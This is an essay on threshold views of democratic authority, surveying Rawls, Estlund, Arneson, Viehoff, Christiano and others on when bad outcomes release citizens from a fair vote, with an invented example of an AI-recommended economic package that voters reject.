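# Threshold Views of Democratic Authority: When Bad Outcomes Release Citizens from Democratic Decisions

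## What is a threshold view of democratic authority?

In political philosophy, a threshold view of democratic authority holds that a democratic decision gives citizens a duty to comply even when a better decision was available, unless the loss it causes exceeds a certain level. This structure comes from ethics, where "threshold deontologists" think that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would bring better results, unless the results of refraining would be terrible.

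Threshold views fall between two simpler positions. Some philosophers think citizens should comply with a decision only so far as complying makes things go better. Others think a fair vote settles what citizens must do, however bad the results. Plenty of people probably believe something in between without having a name for it. They would pay their taxes under a wasteful budget that passed fairly, but balk if an equally fair vote were about to cause a famine.

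### A duty to comply

Democratic authority is the power of a democratic decision to create a duty to comply because of how citizens made it, whatever its content. Suppose a legislature sets a highway speed limit of 55 miles an hour, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). A driver who thinks 60 is safe now has a duty to keep to 55, and would have had a duty to keep to 50 if the legislature had picked 50. Philosophers call this kind of reason "content-independent" because its force does not depend on the merits of the act it requires. Promises, vows and the requests of friends also create such reasons, as the legal philosopher Michael Moore mentions in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989).

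Having authority differs from having permission to rule. The permission is usually called "legitimacy", although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some philosophers tie that word to the justification of coercive power and others to authority itself. In the narrow sense, a legitimate government is one that may make and enforce laws. A government can have either authority or legitimacy without the other. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), a blog of academic philosophers, gives the example of a "pacifist democracy", in which everyone must obey the rules of a central council but the council may never force anyone to do so. That council would have authority without legitimacy. A government might also have permission to make laws that no citizen had a duty to obey. So if a bad enough outcome releases citizens from their duty, it does not follow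 that the state must stop enforcing the law, and certainly not that somebody else may govern instead.

Authority also differs from good advice. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe something, whereas a law gives a citizen reason to do something. Even advice about what to do can lack authority. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose instructions would make a client richer than the client's own judgment would. The client may be foolish to ignore them, but the adviser has no standing to demand compliance or to hold the client accountable for refusing. Darwall was arguing against Joseph Raz, who held that one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directives would help the other act on the reasons they already have better than deciding alone would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority describes two replies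 open to Raz. He could treat the adviser's instructions as recommendations that apply only if the client wants the money, or he could argue that some choices matter more for being one's own. Either reply adds a condition beyond the quality of the guidance, so even Raz need not accept that knowing best is enough for authority.

According to the most common view, a democratic decision has authority that the adviser lacks because it treats citizens as equals. Citizens share one system of law, property and schooling, but they disagree about how to run it and cannot all get their way. A vote gives each of them an equal say. Someone who then refuses to comply with the result claims a right to settle the matter that overrides everyone else's equal right. On this view, citizens owe compliance to one another.

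On the same account, a majority cannot use its authority to strip a minority of the vote, because that would destroy the equality the authority came from. This limit concerns how a decision treats people, and it would apply even if the decision did not reduce prosperity or cause deaths. A threshold view adds a different limit, for decisions that citizens make fairly and that respect everyone's rights, but whose outcomes are too bad.

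Raz, and some democratic theorists after him, think that an authoritative decision both gives a person a reason to comply and excludes some of the considerations she would otherwise act on. If they are right, a citizen who redoes the cost-benefit analysis for every law has already stopped treating the law as an authority, and it is hard to see how a citizen who does treat it as one could notice that a threshold had been crossed. Raz's answer to the general problem was that people should look out for clear cases and ignore the rest. That works for a high threshold, where crossings would be hard to miss, but works badly for a low one, where a citizen would have to keep checking whether some ordinary policy mistake had gone slightly too far.

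### Two kinds of value

Democracy has instrumental value to the extent that it leads to good results. The best-known example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. This is because politicians who face elections and press coverage have an incentive to respond when poor people are in need.

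The intrinsic value of democracy is whatever value it has apart from the quality of its decisions. One candidate is public equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains, roughly, that people are biased and poorly informed about each other's interests, so they will rarely agree on whether a policy treats everyone fairly, but they can all see that each of them has one vote. On this account, an equal say treats people as equals in a way they can recognise even while they disagree about everything else. If this is a real value, a vote that goes badly has it as much as one that goes well.

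Pure instrumentalists, such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, accept only democracy's instrumental value. A threshold view needs something like intrinsic value, because below the threshold the duty to comply has to rest on something other than the results. But intrinsic value alone does not give democracy authority, since one can consistently think that democracy is the best form of government, for whatever reason, and deny that anyone has a duty to obey its decisions.

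The difference between democracy's value and the duty to obey its decisions matters when reading the literature, because remarks that resemble a threshold view are often about something else. For example, Zsolt Kapelner's thesis at Central European University defends a non-instrumental value that citizens realise by relating to one another through democratic institutions, and grants that emergencies may outweigh it. This concession concerns whether to have democracy at all. Someone could accept it and still think that every fair decision binds citizens for as long as their society is democratic.

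### The model in ethics

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while deontologists think morality forbids some acts even when they would have the best results. *Deontological Ethics* (Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes the standard difficulty for deontology. Unless someone tortures an innocent person, a hidden nuclear device will kill ten other innocent people, or a thousand, or a million. Most deontologists are comfortable refusing to torture if it would save only two people. If it would save a million, refusing seems to many people to refute deontology. An absolutist would still refuse, in the spirit of the saying Kant endorsed, "do justice though the world perish".

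Even Robert Nozick, a very strict theorist of rights, considered making an exception to them. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. One may not kill an innocent person even to stop a murderer from killing three others. In a footnote, Nozick mentioned a possible exception for avoiding "catastrophic moral horror" but did not develop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* faults him for never explaining why rights should prevail in all the other cases. Four years later, Charles Fried went further in *Right and Wrong*, writing that it seems "fanatical" to insist on the absolute rule when killing one innocent person may save a whole nation. In *Heaven*, a later essay on whether anything can be absolutely wrong, Fried defends an absolute position against torture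 and finds it disturbing that he once wrote that sentence.

Moore turned the exception into a position in a 1989 article on the report of Israel's Landau Commission, which had largely defended the interrogation methods of the country's General Security Service. He later republished the article as a chapter of his book *Placing Blame*, and Tyler Cook (2017) quotes its central passage in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*. Moore sets a very high threshold for torturing an innocent person. He writes that almost all, and perhaps all, of the decisions a real interrogator will face fall short of it, and that below the threshold the ban works "as absolutely as absolutism". He compares the view to a dam, an image he credits to Raz, where water can rise for a long time but spills over only when it reaches the top.

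Threshold views have the odd implication that going from two lives at stake to three doesn't change what one may do, but adding a single life at some higher number does. Critics have argued from this that any threshold must be arbitrary.

One of those critics, Alexander, wrote what has become a standard summary of Moore's position. According to *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000), one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but once the number is large enough, the act becomes permissible or even mandatory. Alexander adds that good consequences count especially when they avert something horrible, as opposed to making people very well off. Applied to politics, this would make a vote that brings on a disaster quite different from a vote that merely turns down greater wealth.

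Threshold deontologists have not agreed on a number. Thomas Nagel, whom Cook also quotes, suggested the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the ban on killing one. The threshold may also rise with the seriousness of the act, on what Alexander and Moore call a sliding scale, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

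### Carrying the structure over to democracy

Let *B* be the value of outcomes under the best feasible alternative to what the voters chose, and let *D* be the value of outcomes under the democratic decision. The outcome loss is

*L* = *B* − *D*

and on a threshold view the decision keeps its authority as long as *L* is less than some threshold *T*.

The rival positions differ in where they set *T*. Pure instrumentalists set it close to zero. It may be slightly above zero because disobedience does some harm of its own, such as causing confusion and encouraging people with worse judgment to disobey too, but if *B* already accounts for that harm, there is no reason for *T* to be above zero. Absolutists hold that there is no finite *T*, and threshold views cover everything in between. *B* reflects only feasible policies, so an ideal policy that no one could carry out does not count towards it.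 A separate question is whether *T* should be a fixed amount or a share of *B*, or whether a minimum for *D* would work better.

One can read *T* in two ways. On the first reading, equal treatment has a value *V* on the same scale as outcomes, and citizens should comply as long as *L* is smaller than *V*. On the second, *T* is the height of Moore's dam, and losses below it do not count against compliance at all. The two readings can give the same verdicts about what to do, which is roughly why Alexander and Moore worry that threshold deontology may collapse into a kind of consequentialism. The readings differ about a citizen facing a small loss. On the first, the loss gives her some reason to disobey but she has a stronger reason to comply, while on the second it gives her no reason to disobey.

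In an invented example, a democracy has 10 million people and an average income of 40,000 a head, or 400 billion in all. An AI system recommends a package of economic policies, and the voters reject it every time it is proposed. The votes are fair and nobody loses any basic rights. The example assumes that the package would do better than what the voters choose instead. No one in a real country could know this for certain, but assuming it separates the question of what citizens owe each other from the question of whether the AI system is right. Like Darwall's adviser, the AI system has better guidance to offer but, so far, no standing to demand anything.

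If the package would raise income by 1 percent, *B* is 404 billion a year, *D* is 400 billion and *L* is 4 billion, or 400 per person. With *T* set at 100 billion purely for illustration, the vote binds. If instead the package would have kept income at 400 billion and the voters' choice cuts it in half, *L* is 200 billion and the vote does not bind. Income is a crude measure of how good or bad outcomes are, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The formula also does not specify whether *L* is the loss from one year or the total over many, which matters a great deal for a society that votes the same way every year.

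Complying with a "no" means that officials who could bring in the package by decree have a duty not to, and that everyone else has a duty to keep obeying the laws the package would have replaced.

### Where the analogy is loose

A moral constraint forbids an act by a particular agent. The survey chapter *Deontology* gives the example of a person who can prevent someone else from killing two innocent people only by killing one herself. An absolute constraint still forbids her to kill, because her concern must be with what *she* does. Authority, by contrast, is a relation among citizens, who owe each other a duty to obey a decision because they made it together.

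This changes who has a complaint. In the torture case, one person suffers and others gain, so Nozick's objection to using some people for the benefit of others applies fully. An official who imposed the economic package would wrong the voters by overriding them, but she would also make them richer. Their complaint is that she treated their votes as if they did not count. Intuitions about torture help little in deciding how large a loss would outweigh that complaint. The threshold might be lower, since the official hurts nobody in the way a torturer does, or higher, since most of the people who bear the loss voted for it.

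Thresholds on permissions may be a closer model. Alexander and Moore note that these are just as plausible as thresholds on prohibitions. A parent may save her own child instead of two strangers, but the permission presumably ends when the number of strangers is large enough. Some defenders of democracy similarly think of collective self-government as a right, within limits, to make bad decisions about matters the citizens share. The threshold might then mark the end of the electorate's permission to choose badly, although for the individual citizen it still marks the end of a duty.

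The analogy is also weakest for the individual citizen. The interrogator's act decides whether a thousand people live, but a single citizen's obedience usually makes no noticeable difference to what the state achieves, as the philosopher Christopher Wellman has stressed in writing about the duty to obey the law. *L* measures what the whole society loses under the decision, and a taxpayer who stops paying in protest recovers none of it. A finance minister with the power to impose the package might recover nearly all of it. If thresholds depend on the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, as they do in ethics, the minister could be released from the vote at a much lower *L* than the taxpayer.

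## Who makes democratic authority depend on outcomes, and why?

Greenaway's (2015) master's thesis at McGill University, *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, explicitly applies threshold deontology to democracy. Losing a vote once is bearable, partly because the losers may be in the majority next time. But members of an "entrenched minority" have interests that consistently conflict with the majority's, and they cannot reasonably expect to win the majority over. Greenaway asks why they should obey the law at all.

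Greenaway starts from what he calls the Equal Consideration of Interests Principle. A democracy satisfies it by tending to take all its citizens' interests into account, usually through constitutional rights and one vote each, and its laws then create a duty to comply. Following Moore, Greenaway thinks that bad enough consequences can override this duty, and argues that the emergence of an entrenched minority is one such consequence. Once the political process fails to take such a group's fundamental interests into account, its members no longer have to comply, at least until the government acts to correct this, though other citizens presumably still do.

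Greenaway thinks equal votes don't guarantee equal consideration, because some people have more at stake than others. He imagines an office voting on whether to allow smoking indoors. One employee has respiratory problems, and many others want to avoid the walk outside. Everyone has one vote and the smokers win easily, although the employee with respiratory problems has far more at stake than any of them. Giving extra votes to people with strong interests would not solve the problem, because nobody can measure the strength of an interest in a way that others can check. Almost anyone, including people in the majority, could also complain that one vote fails to reflect how much they care. To separate the entrenched minority's complaint from this everyday one, Greenaway proposes two thresholds. One applies to the outcomes of voting and is adapted from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who thinks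 a democracy must accommodate a minimum of everyone's interests. The other applies to the voting procedure itself.

He does not say where either threshold lies. In his introduction he asks at what point consequences become too bad, calls the question pressing, and says it will go "largely unexamined". Later he says only that the neglect must exceed what is reasonably acceptable. A group that had lost twenty votes in a row could not use that standard to work out whether it still had a duty to comply.

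It is also debatable whether this is threshold deontology. In Moore's torture case, the prohibition on torture is valid all along, and the consequences eventually outweigh it. For Greenaway, equal consideration is what makes laws binding in the first place, so when it fails, there seems to be no duty to outweigh.

Greenaway's threshold also doesn't measure outcome loss in the sense of *L*. Suppose that voters in the invented democracy halve everyone's income by repeatedly rejecting the package of economic policies. The citizens who voted for the package have lost every time, but they want prosperity as much as the majority does and disagree only about how to get it. If the loss falls evenly, there is no entrenched minority, and Greenaway's argument releases nobody however large *L* becomes.

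### Limits of injustice

John Rawls had already put limits on the duty to obey democratic laws, without using the language of thresholds. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) holds that when a society's main institutions are reasonably just, citizens must obey even unjust laws, as long as those laws "do not exceed certain limits of injustice".

Rawls argues for compliance on the grounds that people have a natural duty to support just institutions. Even a just constitution will sometimes produce unjust laws, because it has to rely on some form of voting, and majorities make mistakes through ignorance or self-interest. Rawls imagines people meeting to choose a constitution. None of them can find a workable procedure that always decides in their favour, and agreeing on an imperfect one is better than having no agreement. Anyone who supports a just constitution must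 therefore go along with majority rule, including on some occasions when the majority is wrong, though they don't have to believe that the majority was right.

The limits come from the same imagined agreement, in which people accept majority rule and agree to put up with only a fair share of each other's mistakes. The burden of injustice should therefore fall more or less evenly on different groups in the long run, which is why Rawls doubts that minorities who have suffered injustice for many years must comply. The hardship from unjust policies should also not be too heavy in any one case, and no one has to accept the denial of basic liberties, their own or anyone else's.

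The limit on hardship is the closest of these to a threshold on outcomes, because it depends on how much people lose. Rawls doesn't say how much loss is too much, and he warns readers not to expect a theory of civil disobedience to contain principles precise enough to decide actual cases. But his "duty of civility" not to use the faults of institutions as a ready excuse for disobedience suggests that the limit is fairly high.

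A policy can make a country poorer without being unjust, and in that case Rawls's limits don't apply. His example is how much a society should save. He thinks justice excludes the extremes but leaves a range of acceptable rates, within which the majority's decision is authoritative in practice. A vote for somewhat slower growth could easily fall within such a range. But a vote that halved everyone's income would arguably be unjust, because Rawls thinks economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off, and such a vote would leave them with half of what they could have had.

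Rawls gives majority rule a "subordinate place" and justifies it as the best available way of getting just and effective legislation, not as valuable for its own sake, although he also says that letting a minority decide would violate equality. His view fits awkwardly with a threshold view. The duty to comply with any single law remains even when the result is bad, as a threshold view requires. But if some other system produced much better laws and respected everyone's liberties equally well, it is unclear how much of the case for majority rule would remain.

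### The argument from paternalism

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, the philosopher David Estlund (2019) asks how much better another system would have to be before democracy as a whole stopped being morally required. The alternative he considers is "epistocracy", or rule by the wise, in which people who make better political decisions have more votes or are the only ones who can vote. Estlund defends democracy, but he assumes for the sake of argument that an epistocracy would govern better.

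1. Adults have a right to make their own mistakes in matters that concern only themselves. Even Darwall's financial adviser may not seize a client's bank account. This right comes from each person's claim to run her own life, and she does not have to earn it by choosing well.
2. The right nevertheless has limits that depend on competence. Parents may overrule a young child, for example. Estlund calls this the "competence gap proviso", and it has two parts: the person must be "below some threshold of competence", and interference must "to a sufficient degree avoid serious error". When both conditions hold, paternalism is sometimes permissible.
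3. Citizens may have a similar right against unequal political subjection. Democracy doesn't free people from each other's power, since each of them has to obey laws that the others helped to make. But no one in a democracy has a legal power over other people that they lack over her. Giving some citizens extra votes would end this symmetry, and the fact that they would make better laws doesn't seem to be enough to justify it.
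4. If competence limits the right against paternalism, it may limit the right against unequal subjection too. When voters are incompetent enough, and a different arrangement would avoid enough serious error, it might be permissible to give the wiser citizens more power.

Estlund points out that the name "competence gap" is slightly misleading, because a reasonably competent adult keeps her right against interference even if somebody else is far more competent than she is.

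The right against paternalism doesn't come from good results, but it still has exceptions for people who would choose badly enough. If Estlund's analogy holds, democratic authority could have similar exceptions, so defenders of democracy can't fully answer complaints about bad decisions by saying, as they often do, that democracy is about equality and was never supposed to depend on its results.

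Two further points seem to support epistocracy. First, almost everyone thinks young children should not vote, and so accepts some competence requirement for voting. Defenders of democracy therefore have to explain why the requirement should be as low as it is. Second, voting affects other people. Someone who mismanages her own savings has a fairly strong claim to be left alone, but a weaker one if she is helping to mismanage everyone's. The right to an equal vote might therefore be easier to override than the right to run one's own life.

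Estlund does not conclude that epistocracy is justified. He says he is "by no means suggesting" that democrats have no answer, only that they need one. In the abstract of the published version of *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2021), he writes that the ban on taking charge is "unlikely to be absolute" and calls the analogy rough.

He also identifies a weakness in it. A democratic law that makes people wear seat belts for their own good is paternalistic, but it doesn't subject anyone unequally, because everyone had an equal part in making it and everyone has to obey it. So the exceptions to the right against paternalism aren't exceptions to the right against unequal subjection, which might be harder to override. The exclusion of children from voting is still evidence that the right against unequal subjection has some exceptions. But children grow up, so over a whole life each person spends the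 same number of years without a vote, whereas an adult who failed a competence test might never get one.

Estlund finds that the same challenge arises for other defences of democracy, including his own. He thinks that a political arrangement must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by the educated fails this test, because people could reasonably suspect that the educated come disproportionately from certain groups and that this bias cancels out the benefits of their education. But one can still ask why a society should forgo much better and more just decisions for the sake of such acceptability. Estlund thinks democrats could try to show that equality is important enough to outweigh the better decisions, that democracies decide well enough for the difference to be small, or both. He doubts that the appeal to equality will succeed without some appeal to the quality of democratic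 decisions.

His proviso would make a threshold view more demanding than the formula *L* < *T*. If *c* is the competence of the electorate and *c*\* is the minimum, then the better-informed may take over only if

*c* < *c*\* and *L* > *T*

Citizens are released from a decision only if the loss is large and the voters were incompetent. Voters who rejected the economic package after a serious debate, on evidence that really was unclear, could halve the national income without being incompetent. If they were hopelessly incompetent but the package would have added only 1 percent to income, the loss would be too small. Most people would probably want an exception to the incompetence requirement for famines and similar disasters, where it is hard to care whether the voters had thought carefully.

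Estlund's argument also concerns who may hold power, rather than what citizens owe to decisions already made. A country might be justified in moving to an epistocracy next year while its citizens still have a duty to obey this year's laws. To show that this duty has a threshold, one would have to add that democratic decisions lose their authority when the right to an equal vote is overridden.

### How much an equal say is worth

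Richard Arneson denies that there is any such right. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he holds that a society ought to have whichever political system would produce the best consequences, judged impartially. On this view, a political system is a tool, and nobody has a claim to a share in it apart from the good that sharing it would do. An undemocratic government would not have to be good to be justified, only slightly less bad than the feasible alternatives. Arneson therefore has no use for a threshold at which bad outcomes end democratic authority.

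Arneson tries to bring out this intuition with a story about five strangers stranded high on a mountain. The slope is so steep that they have to rope themselves together and agree on a route. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are novices. The novices propose that all five vote, since the decision affects them all equally. The mountaineers, who are also stronger, insist on deciding by themselves. Arneson sides with the mountaineers. He argues that they aren't being paternalistic, because a bad choice by the novices would endanger the whole party.

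Arneson thinks the novices have no right to vote even when their lives are not at risk. He considers the objection that they have a weak right to an equal say, which the danger of death outweighs. In response, he changes the story so that the slope is gentler, the snow is soft, and the worst that can happen is broken bones or another night of agony in the cold. He still sees no right to vote. He reaches the same conclusion when the mountain is so tall that the five will spend their whole lives climbing down it, a case meant to answer the worry that people accept rule by experts only in emergencies.

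Broken bones are still a lot to risk for an equal say, though. Suppose instead that both routes are safe but one has slightly better views, and the mountaineers are better at predicting which. If the mountaineers forced the novices to follow them, many people would think this wronged the novices, even if everyone enjoyed the views. That would be enough for a threshold above zero. Arneson also replies that politics is always high-stakes, so a small reason in favour of equality would never decide anything. This is plausible for the choice of a whole political system, but less so for a single decision, such as a vote on what to call a street.

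Instrumentalists such as Arneson can believe in a duty to obey democratic laws, but for them it lasts only while obedience does some good. Arneson describes a beach where a boatload of refugees has sunk offshore. The sunbathers have a duty to help, but only a few of them have lifeguard training and know how to organise a rescue. The others can help effectively only by following the lifeguards' orders, so they have a duty to obey. In the same way, he argues, people have a duty to support a functioning government because anarchy is so dangerous. If only an undemocratic government could function (a "big if", Arneson says), they would have a duty to cooperate with it.

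Arneson also does not think that experts have a right to rule. Experts might pass better laws and still make society worse, for example because having the vote makes people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. An instrumentalist has to include such effects in *B*, the value of the best alternative. So even for Arneson, a policy that would work better if voters chose it may not be better if someone imposes it on them.

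A defender of democratic authority has to explain what would be lost if experts took over and everything went well. Daniel Viehoff gives one of the more detailed answers in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014). He first rejects a popular argument that people who disobey a democratic law give their own opinion a special status they deny to everyone else's. He replies that someone who breaks a law because it is unjust is acting on the injustice. She does not think her opinion would give her a reason to do anything if it turned out to be wrong, so she isn't claiming for herself the kind of authority she refuses to give voters.

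Viehoff looks instead at what it takes to live with someone as an equal. He imagines a married couple who care about each other equally and have the same rights, but one of them has much more money and can use offers and threats to get her way. Even if she does this only for the good of them both, their marriage isn't equal. In another example, a couple want to lead a Christian life, and one of them is a church deacon who knows far more about what that involves. They would make better decisions if the deacon made all the important ones, but they still have a reason to share those decisions, because otherwise they would lose something valuable about their marriage.

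Viehoff thinks citizens have a similar reason not to let wealth, strength or superior knowledge decide how they live together. But they disagree and need common rules. To set those rules without relying on unequal power, they need a procedure that gives each of them equal power, and they have to treat its results as binding even when the results are mistaken.

This also explains why a single taxpayer should comply even when her disobedience would do no harm. Viehoff imagines a tax code that would be slightly better if it exempted exactly one person. With her tax inspector's cooperation, that person could stop paying without disrupting the system. If only the outcome mattered, she ought to stop paying. But she would then be using a power over the common rules that other people probably don't have.

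Citizens have the same equal power after a disastrous vote as after a sensible one, so this reason for obedience doesn't weaken as outcomes get worse. But Viehoff accepts that the quality of decisions can outweigh the value of equal control. He suggests in a footnote that there may be limits to the friendship one can have with "a moral sage". In politics, a procedure can lack authority because it is so unlikely to reach the right conclusion that the expected harm to justice or the common good is greater than the benefit to equality. This is close to the version of the threshold view in which equal treatment has a value *V* and citizens should comply while *L* is smaller.

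However, Viehoff does not want citizens to make this comparison every time they vote. Someone who is ready to disobey whenever a vote goes wrong already holds a threat over her fellow citizens, even if she never carries it out. Viehoff thinks citizens should instead ask whether a general rule of disobeying in certain circumstances would do enough good to make up for that threat. Like Raz's advice to look out only for clear cases, this favours a high threshold, since a rule of disobeying over small losses would put nearly every budget under threat of disobedience.

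A decision can also lack authority because of how citizens voted. Viehoff thinks an equal relationship requires people to care about each other's interests as well as share power. If citizens vote only for their own benefit, obeying the result does not sustain a valuable relationship between them, and the result can lack authority even if it is only somewhat unjust. Viehoff's reason for compliance has its full force if voters rejected the economic package because they honestly thought it would fail, however much they lost. But if a majority rejected it to protect their own position at everyone else's expense, the vote might not bind even if the loss was small.

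An outcome can also damage equality directly. Arneson imagines a version of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland in which Catholics kept the vote and their freedom of speech while a stable Protestant majority passed laws subordinating them. He argues that people who value equal relationships should sometimes prefer an undemocratic ruler who would maintain equality among everyone else. Viehoff could answer that such a majority lacks the concern for others that authority requires. But well-meaning voters could also choose economic policies that slowly make the poor dependent on the rich, which would reduce the equality that was supposed to justify obedience. A loss of the same size that fell evenly on everyone would not have this effect.

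## What happens to authority once the threshold is crossed?

If a disastrous vote lacks authority, citizens may have no duty to comply with it, or they may have a duty that something else outweighs. They may be free to ignore only one law, or the whole government. Even if they no longer have a duty to obey, it doesn't follow that somebody wiser may now decide, which is a much stronger claim, though many people would assume it.

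### Removed or outweighed

*Judicial Review and Democratic Authority* (Brettschneider 2011) gives the example of a woman who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and sees an accident on the way. She should stop and help, but the accident outweighs her duty to her friend without cancelling it, so she still owes an apology and should turn up late if she can. *Consent to Unjust Institutions* (van der Vossen 2021) gives the example of a bank robber, Andy, who promises Ben half of the loot. If Andy has a change of heart and returns all the money to the bank, he owes Ben nothing and has nothing to regret about the broken promise, because he never had a duty to keep it.

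In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) draws a similar distinction for democratic decisions. A "countervailing" consideration weighs against the duty to comply and may or may not outweigh it. An "undercutting" consideration removes the basis of the duty, so there is no duty left to outweigh.

A limit on democratic authority either undercuts that authority or merely outweighs it, depending on which principle the limit comes from. Christiano thinks democratic decisions bind because they realise public equality. The same principle supports liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience, and a guaranteed economic minimum. It also forbids a majority to strip a minority of the vote, so this is an "internal" limit, and breaching it undercuts the decision's authority. An "external" limit comes from some other principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives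 the example of a fair vote to start an unjust war. Citizens have a reason to go along with the vote, because that is how they treat one another as equals, but they also have a duty to the people their country is about to attack. The second duty may well be stronger, but the vote still treated citizens as equals, so the duty would outweigh its authority without undercutting it.

By this test, worse outcomes are usually an external limit on democratic authority. A decision that makes everyone poorer doesn't change their votes or rights. Christiano says that even major injustices don't undercut democratic authority unless they amount to public inequality, so a merely bad economic policy presumably doesn't either and can at most outweigh the duty to comply.

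The exception is a loss that pushes people below the economic minimum. In the invented democracy, a vote that halved everyone's income would reduce an income of 15,000 to 7,500. If nobody can exercise their rights effectively on 7,500, the vote also crosses an internal limit.

Brettschneider thinks that limits on democratic authority can outweigh that authority but never cancel it. Even a law that violates basic rights keeps some authority if a democratic legislature passed it. He thinks people who rightly break such a law should still accept their punishment, partly because of that particular law's authority and not just the legal system's. He agrees with the US Supreme Court's decision in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) to strike down a Texas ban on burning the American flag, but thinks it would have been better if the legislature had changed the law, because citizens would then have endorsed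 free speech through their representatives.

He worries that Christiano cannot account for what is lost when a court has to step in. If an equal say is valuable in itself, some of that value should survive a bad decision. Democracy starts to look like a mere means to just decisions if all of that value disappears when a decision is unjust enough.

Christiano replies that something can be valuable for its own sake but only under certain conditions, an idea he takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. For example, one might think that a sadist's pleasure has no value and still hold that pleasure is normally good in itself. He agrees that a just decision by the assembly would have been better, since a court's decision can never have the same kind of value, but he denies that anything valuable is lost when the court strikes down the unjust law. He thinks that accepting punishment may express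 good faith or respect for law in general, and he points out that the laws Martin Luther King opposed did not have strong democratic credentials.

Christiano then gives the counterexample of a legislature that forbids one citizen, who has done nothing wrong, from voting in an election or two. The law clearly should not stand, but if every democratic decision carries weight, it is hard to see how the loss of one person's vote could outweigh it.

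Brettschneider could answer that the law, besides denying someone a vote, publicly marks her as inferior, which is a serious wrong however few elections she misses. But to get the right verdict every time, he would have to say that this wrong always outweighs the fact that the law passed democratically. The law's remaining authority would then never change what anyone should do, though it might still be a reason to apologize to the majority. Christiano's view therefore seems stronger for denials of basic rights. It doesn't extend to outcome loss, because tiny losses of income plainly do not defeat a vote's authority.

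Van der Vossen raises a related problem for balancing, although he is writing about consent and not democracy in particular. In his example, a government taxes everyone one dollar to enrich the president. Each taxpayer contributes very little to the injustice, so if they have all consented to obey, each of them seems obligated to pay. In a country of 10 million people, the president would receive 10 million dollars.

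He concludes that consent has built-in limits. Someone who promises to help fix a friend's car has to pass the wrench when asked, but doesn't have to buy an expensive new part, because the promise never covered that. Likewise, he thinks consent to a government never covers obedience to unjust laws. These limits are compatible with content-independence. The helper passes the wrench because she promised to help, whatever the merits of passing wrenches, even though her promise doesn't cover everything. Similarly, a citizen can obey ordinary laws because they passed fairly and still believe that no vote could oblige her to go along with a famine.

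The problem with building an outcome threshold into the duty in this way is that citizens have no shared sense of how much national income a vote may cost, whereas friends roughly agree on what helping with a car involves.

For most losses of income, outweighing seems the better description. The citizens who voted to halve their income still treated each other as equals, and anyone who overrode them would have something to apologise for. But outweighing makes it harder to keep the threshold high. If a decision's fairness is weighed against its content, it's unclear why the content should have to be terrible to outweigh the fairness. Stemplowska and Swift (2018) accept this in *Dethroning Democratic Legitimacy*, which is about when a state may enforce a decision. They reject the conventional view that only grave injustice makes enforcement wrong, and would instead weigh legitimacy against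 justice case by case. Anyone who wants a high threshold and also believes in weighing has to argue that an equal say is worth a great deal.

### One law or the whole government

On Christiano's account, a law that violates core democratic or liberal rights loses its authority, but citizens still have to obey the assembly's other laws. They may also have practical reasons to obey the bad law, for example if breaking it would make the rest of the legal system work less well. Viehoff uses the term "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that do not bind the people subject to them.

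The economic minimum works differently, because people may fall below it when the assembly fails to act, with no particular law to blame. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains that for Christiano this failure weakens the assembly's authority in general. Christiano also suggests that people below the minimum don't have to recognise as extensive a right to rule as everyone else does. Ten objects that if the injustice is clear, it should matter to all citizens, as it does when an assembly violates some people's liberal rights, because the assembly acts in everyone's name.

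It isn't obvious what it means for authority to be weaker without being gone. One possibility is that *T* falls, so smaller losses release people. If *T* was 100 billion for a government that provided for everyone, it might be 60 billion for one that let some citizens go hungry, even for decisions unrelated to hunger.

Authority can also lapse for one group over one area of policy. A persistent minority, much like Greenaway's entrenched minority, nearly always loses votes, even if the majority sincerely tries to treat it well. Christiano suggests giving such groups partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation, and thinks this fits much of international law on indigenous peoples. For instance, such a group might run its own schools and manage its own land while paying the same national taxes as everyone else.

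Christiano's book adds a "minimum outcome standard" to address the problem of persistent minorities. By this standard, a society treats a group unjustly if the group's interests fall below a certain level. The standard is a floor because it depends on how well the group is doing, not on how much better it could have done. Meeting it isn't enough for public equality, because a dictator could meet it without letting anyone vote.

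Ten objects that this makes authority depend on outcomes, although Christiano had said that unjust results do not affect the authority of a fair procedure so long as they respect public equality. If a group's poor outcomes can weaken that authority, it is unclear why only persistent minorities should qualify. Ten mentions migrants, and criminals who serve excessive sentences because voters believe myths about punishment. These groups may be worse off than a persistent minority, whose members have the same votes and liberal rights as everyone else and may keep losing only because of how interests happen to be distributed.

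Ten makes a similar point about the economic minimum. Christiano includes it because people need some resources to exercise their rights, but they also need a decent education to do so. If every failure to provide such things limited authority, a fair procedure would settle very little.

Christiano replies that the existence of a persistent minority violates public equality, because its members can vote but cannot effectively influence the law. Everyone should have a say because people have an interest in correcting for others' biases, feeling at home in their society, and being recognised as equals. Never winning sets back these interests. Abizadeh similarly argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majoritarians overlook the power of numbers, and so fail to explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. Christiano holds that other major injustices leave democratic authority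 intact unless they amount to public inequality.

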